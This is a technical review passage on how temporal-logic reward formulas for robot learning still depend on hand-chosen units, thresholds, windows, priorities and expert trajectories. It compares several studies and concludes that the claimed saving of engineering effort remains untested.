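Logic-derived rewards replaced many abstract weights with physically meaningful numbers, such as distances and deadlines, but engineers still had to choose most of them. They also had to put margins with different units on a common scale, set time windows and decide which requirements mattered most. Some newer methods take these numbers from successful robot trajectories. In the papers that report how these trajectories were obtained, the robots that produced them had first been trained on conventional hand-designed rewards. No study measured whether writing a formula takes less work than designing a reward by hand.

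### Units and scales

Robustness treats every margin as a plain number, so changing a unit can change what a robot learns first. In Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's quadrotor task, the formula combines a distance limit of 0.05 metres with a rotation limit of 5 degrees per second. A drone that came no closer than 1 metre to its goal during a window and rotated at 40 degrees per second would miss these limits by 0.95 metres and 35 degrees per second.

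| Unit for rotation | Distance margin | Rotation margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees per second | −0.95 | −35 | −35 |
| Radians per second | −0.95 | −0.61 | −0.95 |

The same requirement rewards different behaviour depending on whether rotation is measured in degrees or radians. With degrees, only slower rotation raises the reward until the drone is rotating at less than about 6 degrees per second, and flying closer to the goal earns nothing before then. With radians, the distance sets the reward, and at 1 metre from the goal, rotating more slowly earns nothing extra unless the drone is rotating faster than about 59 degrees per second.

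Balakrishnan and Deshmukh warn that such differences can make training erratic. They give the limit in degrees per second but don't state which unit their program used. They avoided the problem in their cart-pole task by using a version of robustness that always lies between 0 and 1, but they used the ordinary minimum and maximum for the quadrotor.

The mismatch was larger on the Baxter robot that learned to place toast. Its gripper position runs from 0 to 100, so a half-open gripper is 50 units from its target, while the hand is seldom more than a metre or two from the toaster. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper margins by hand. They warned that without rescaling, training could improve one part of the task and neglect the rest. They left automatic rescaling to future work.

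Adding the margins instead of taking the minimum doesn't help. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) gives the example of a car whose margin can reach 60 mph for speed but only 1.6 degrees for steering angle, so the sum hardly reflects the steering.

Besides dealing with different units, an engineer may want some violations to count more than others. The speed-limit formula that Qian and Mitsch took from a train protection model mixes acceleration, speed and position. It assumes a maximum braking force, and they thought that a car with better brakes than the model assumes should lose less reward than a car that speeds.

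Qian and Mitsch therefore wrote their own rescaling functions for parts of the formula. One takes the cube root of a speeding violation smaller than 1 and the cube of a larger one. In metres per second, speeding by 0.5 becomes a violation of 0.79, and speeding by 2 becomes 8. These functions depend on the unit even more than plain robustness does. In kilometres per hour, the same 2 metres per second is 7.2, and its cube is 373, about 47 times the 8 above. The two researchers briefly saw cars break the safety condition when the penalty was too weak.

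HPRS handles units better. It divides each violation by the worst possible one and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a score between 0 and 1 that is the same in metres or centimetres. But someone has to supply the worst value, and that choice affects the reward. If a robot is 5 metres from its target and the worst distance is set to 10 metres, its score is 0.5, and reaching the target adds 0.5. If the worst distance is set to 100 metres, the score is already 0.95, and reaching the target adds only 0.05.

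### Thresholds, deadlines and windows

A formula needs a number for each condition. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh chose 5 centimetres and 5 seconds for the quadrotor. For HPRS, Berducci and colleagues set a limit for each of the racing car's five comfort requirements. Such limits are easier to check than abstract weights, but they are still choices that affect the reward.

Li and colleagues made time limits optional in their logic because an unsuitable one can make a task impossible for the robot's hardware. A robot putting a beer in the fridge needs to open the door, place the bottle and close the door in that order, but the exact time each step takes often doesn't matter.

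The BHNR reward doesn't use a time limit on its outermost operator, but it adds a window, which was 15 steps long for the cart-pole and 100 for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's window was exactly as long as the stretch of flight that PPO collected before each update. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh may have chosen it to suit the algorithm, since it covers only a tenth of the time before the deadline in their formula. They did not report results for other window lengths.

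For their handwritten gait formulas, Atasever and colleagues had better grounds for their numbers. They set the window to 30 steps because a slow walking cycle takes about that long. To decide when the robot should change gait, they used the Froude number,

Fr = v² / (g·h),

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the leg length. Biologists use it to compare the speeds at which animals of different sizes change gait. With reference values of 0.15 and 0.74 and a leg length of 0.41 metres, the formula gives speeds of about 0.78 and 1.73 metres per second. The researchers used 0.7 and 1.7.

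At first they required the robot to keep at least two feet on the ground, but they dropped this rule when they began to train the bound, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground at times. Deciding whether and when to drop it was also part of the tuning, although the decision doesn't appear as a number in any formula.

### Priorities and payments

HPRS requires an engineer to assign each requirement to one of three classes instead of setting weights, and this choice can matter more than a weight. The racing car's maximum speed belongs to the comfort class. Suppose a car has safely completed half a lap and meets every comfort requirement. If it then goes slightly too fast and its score for maximum speed drops from 1 to 0.95, its potential falls by 0.025. If the engineer had put maximum speed in the safety class, the same mistake would cut the potential from 4.5 to 1 and end the episode.

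The number of requirements also acts as a weight, because HPRS adds up the comfort scores. A speed range written as two requirements, a minimum and a maximum, can contribute twice as much as the same range written as one, so an engineer who splits a requirement to make the list clearer also changes the reward.

Reward machines contain explicit numerical rewards. In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' cart-pole task, the cart received 1 per step at the start, 2 at A and 10 in B. These numbers determine how much risk is worth taking, but the task description doesn't determine which values are right. Suppose 450 steps are left and a failed attempt to reach B drops the pole at once and earns no reward. Leaving A is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 59%. If the reward in B were 5 instead of 10, that limit would be about 35%.

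### Numbers taken from successful robots

Of the methods compared with hand-designed rewards, Video2STL automates the most of these choices. For the arm tasks, a program fits the numbers in the formulas to 70% of the successful robot trajectories and uses the other 30% to filter the formulas. The PushCube task alone has seven thresholds and five time limits to fit.

If a formula requires a quantity to stay below a limit, the program sets the limit near the top of the values in the successful trajectories, for example at the 95th percentile. For a minimum, it uses a low percentile. It sets time limits the same way, using the delays between events. It also divides each short formula's robustness by a typical value from the same trajectories, so that no formula dominates because of its units.

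Someone still has to choose the percentile. In their earlier gait paper, Atasever and colleagues gave the 99th as an example. The choice affects how strict the reward is when the formula uses "always", because one bad step violates the whole formula. If each step had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the limit, only 21% of 30-step windows from successful trajectories would satisfy the formula, compared with 74% if the chance were 1%. The true shares are probably higher, because real errors tend to occur in clusters. A percentile also doesn't account for physics, as shown by the tolerance that let a peg fall over.

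The arm experiments still required other choices. Atasever and colleagues set one weight for feedback at every step and another for progress through the long formula. They also chose the window and decided which long formula represents the task. The model may use only 12 terms to describe states and events, and the robot must be able to measure each one. "Near", for instance, becomes the distance between the hand and the object. If the video shows something important that the terms don't cover, the model has to report the gap, and a person can then extend the list.

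Much less of the reward was set automatically for the four-legged robot. The paper's appendix lists about 30 numbers in the GPT-5.6 version's reward that were not fitted, including a trunk tilt limit of 0.30 radians (17 degrees), a height tolerance of 8 centimetres and separate time limits for each gait. The researchers also set the scale of every formula to 1 instead of fitting it. This conflicts with their general description of the method, in which all thresholds, time limits and scales come from trajectories.

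A person may not have chosen all of these numbers. For the version with formulas from Qwen, GPT-5.6 wrote the code that turned the formulas into a reward, and it used nearly the same settings. The version with formulas from Gemini allowed a tilt of only 7 or 8 degrees. Having a language model pick a tolerance saves an engineer time, but somebody still has to check that the number is sensible.

### Where the successful trajectories came from

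The researchers don't state what produced the successful arm trajectories. For the four-legged robot, they filtered the GPT-5.6 and Qwen formulas with 50 runs of a "trot expert" at speeds between 0.5 and 1.6 metres per second. They also don't explain how they trained this expert. It may be the trotting specialist from their gait paper, which learned from a revised version of Barkour's hand-designed reward.

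If the trot expert is the same policy, the automatic method started from a reward that somebody had already designed and tuned. Its formulas would then save work only if engineers can reuse them or if they produce better behaviour than the original reward. The comparison between Video2STL and the hand-designed reward would also be less independent than it looks, because a reward very similar to the losing hand-designed one helped to shape Video2STL's reward.

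The expert also influenced which parts of the dog's movement the robot learned. GPT-5.6 wrote 11 formulas from the video. The researchers tested 10 of them on the expert's runs, and four passed. A formula that described the dog correctly would still have failed if the expert moved differently. The test rejected every formula about when the feet touch down or lift off. It kept the two about diagonal pairs of feet being on the ground or in the air together, which suit a trotting robot.

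However, fitted formulas don't limit a robot to what the expert can do. In the gait paper, the bounding expert's runs covered only 1.5 to 1.8 metres per second, because the researchers couldn't obtain reliable runs at higher speeds. When they tested the three experts, always using the one trained for the commanded speed, the robot missed the target in every test from 1.9 metres per second upwards. The policy trained on the formulas passed every test up to 2.0 metres per second.

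### Priorities from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also supply the weights between formulas. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, let the engineer write the formulas and infer from a few demonstrations how much each one should count. Training repeats a cycle:

1. Calculate the robustness of every formula for every demonstration, rescaled to a common range.
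2. Rank the formulas by how well the demonstrations satisfy them, and give higher-ranked formulas more weight.
3. Score each demonstration by its weighted robustness. Use the scores to assign rewards to the states it passed through, and train a model to predict rewards for other states.
4. Train a policy on these rewards, then use its best episodes as demonstrations in the next cycle.

Suppose a demonstration satisfies three formulas with margins of 3, 1 and 0. The formulas get ranks of 3, 2 and 1, and an exponential function turns these ranks into weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Margins of 3, 2.9 and 2.8 would give the same weights, because only their order matters.

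This method assumes that demonstrators satisfy the most important requirements best, which may not be true. A robot that reaches for an object high above a table can easily stay far from the table, so the method would give a high weight to avoiding the table even if the demonstrator cared more about precision.

Puranic and colleagues counter such imbalances with a second score, which adds up the margins and subtracts λ times the differences between every pair of them. The engineer chooses λ, which must be at least 0 and less than 1. An episode with margins of 1, 1 and 0.1 scores 2.1 − 1.8λ, and one with three margins of 0.6 scores 1.8, so the uneven episode scores higher only if λ is below about 0.17. The engineer no longer needs a weight for each formula but still has to set this trade-off. The method also assumes that the engineer knows the possible range of every margin in advance.

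The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks: reaching a position, moving a surgical tool to a needle, placing a cube and opening a door. With five demonstrations per task, the trained policies succeeded in over 99% of attempts on the first two tasks, 96% with the cube and 100% with the door, although only four of the cube demonstrations and three of the door demonstrations had succeeded. On the needle task, the weights of the two formulas ended up equal, as the researchers wanted.

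Puranic and colleagues took their demonstrations from agents they had trained on an expert's dense reward, so the method still depended on a hand-designed reward in these experiments. It could avoid this if people guided the robot to produce the demonstrations. The researchers compared the number of demonstrations they used with the number other imitation methods needed, which their summary puts between 16 and 100. They did not compare their policies with the agents they had trained directly on the expert's reward.

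### The choices side by side

| Study | Set by hand | Automatic | Tuning of the rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Thresholds, gripper scale | Reward from the formula | Grid search in simulation, by hand on Baxter |
| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh | Limits, deadline, window | Reward at each step of the window | Quadrotor coefficients from earlier work |
| Berducci and colleagues (HPRS) | Classes, limits, worst values | Weights between classes | Environment's own reward |
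| Qian and Mitsch | Rescaling functions, penalties for slow driving, energy and jerk | Speed condition from a verified model | Published reward, higher learning rate |
| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, cart-pole | Payments, time limits | Tracking of stages | Same payments without the added formula |
| Atasever and colleagues, handwritten gaits | Formulas, window, percentiles | Thresholds and weights from expert runs | Barkour's standard reward |
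| Atasever and colleagues, Video2STL on arms | Terms, two weights, window, percentiles | Formulas, thresholds, time limits, scales | Benchmark's standard reward |
| Atasever and colleagues, Video2STL on Barkour | Terms, speed-tracking rewards, about 30 numbers (some perhaps from a language model) | Formulas and their filtering | Barkour's standard reward |
| Puranic and colleagues | Formulas, range of each margin, λ | Weights between formulas | No rival reward |

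### How much work went into each side

Li and colleagues documented the most effort on a rival reward, but they don't report how many combinations of coefficients they tried, either in simulation or on Baxter. The hand-designed reward may therefore have failed on Baxter because no good combination exists or because they stopped searching too soon.

Most of the other teams used an existing reward unchanged. Its designers may have worked on it for months, but for their own algorithm and settings, which put it at a disadvantage under different ones. Berducci and colleagues reduced this disadvantage in their HPRS experiments by tuning SAC for the original rewards. For PPO, they used published settings that other researchers had already tuned for the same tasks. The HPRS results therefore probably don't depend on favourable tuning of the algorithm.

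None of the studies in the table reports how many hours an engineer spent on a formula or a reward, or how many versions preceded the final one. The available evidence is partial. Atasever and colleagues, for example, tested five window lengths for their handwritten gait formulas and for a set written by GPT-5.5. For hand-designed rewards, the practitioners who set Lunar Lander weights for Muslimani and colleagues made more than 40 changes on average. Nobody has counted how often people revise a formula's thresholds, windows and classes for the same task, so the claim that formulas save engineers work remains untested.
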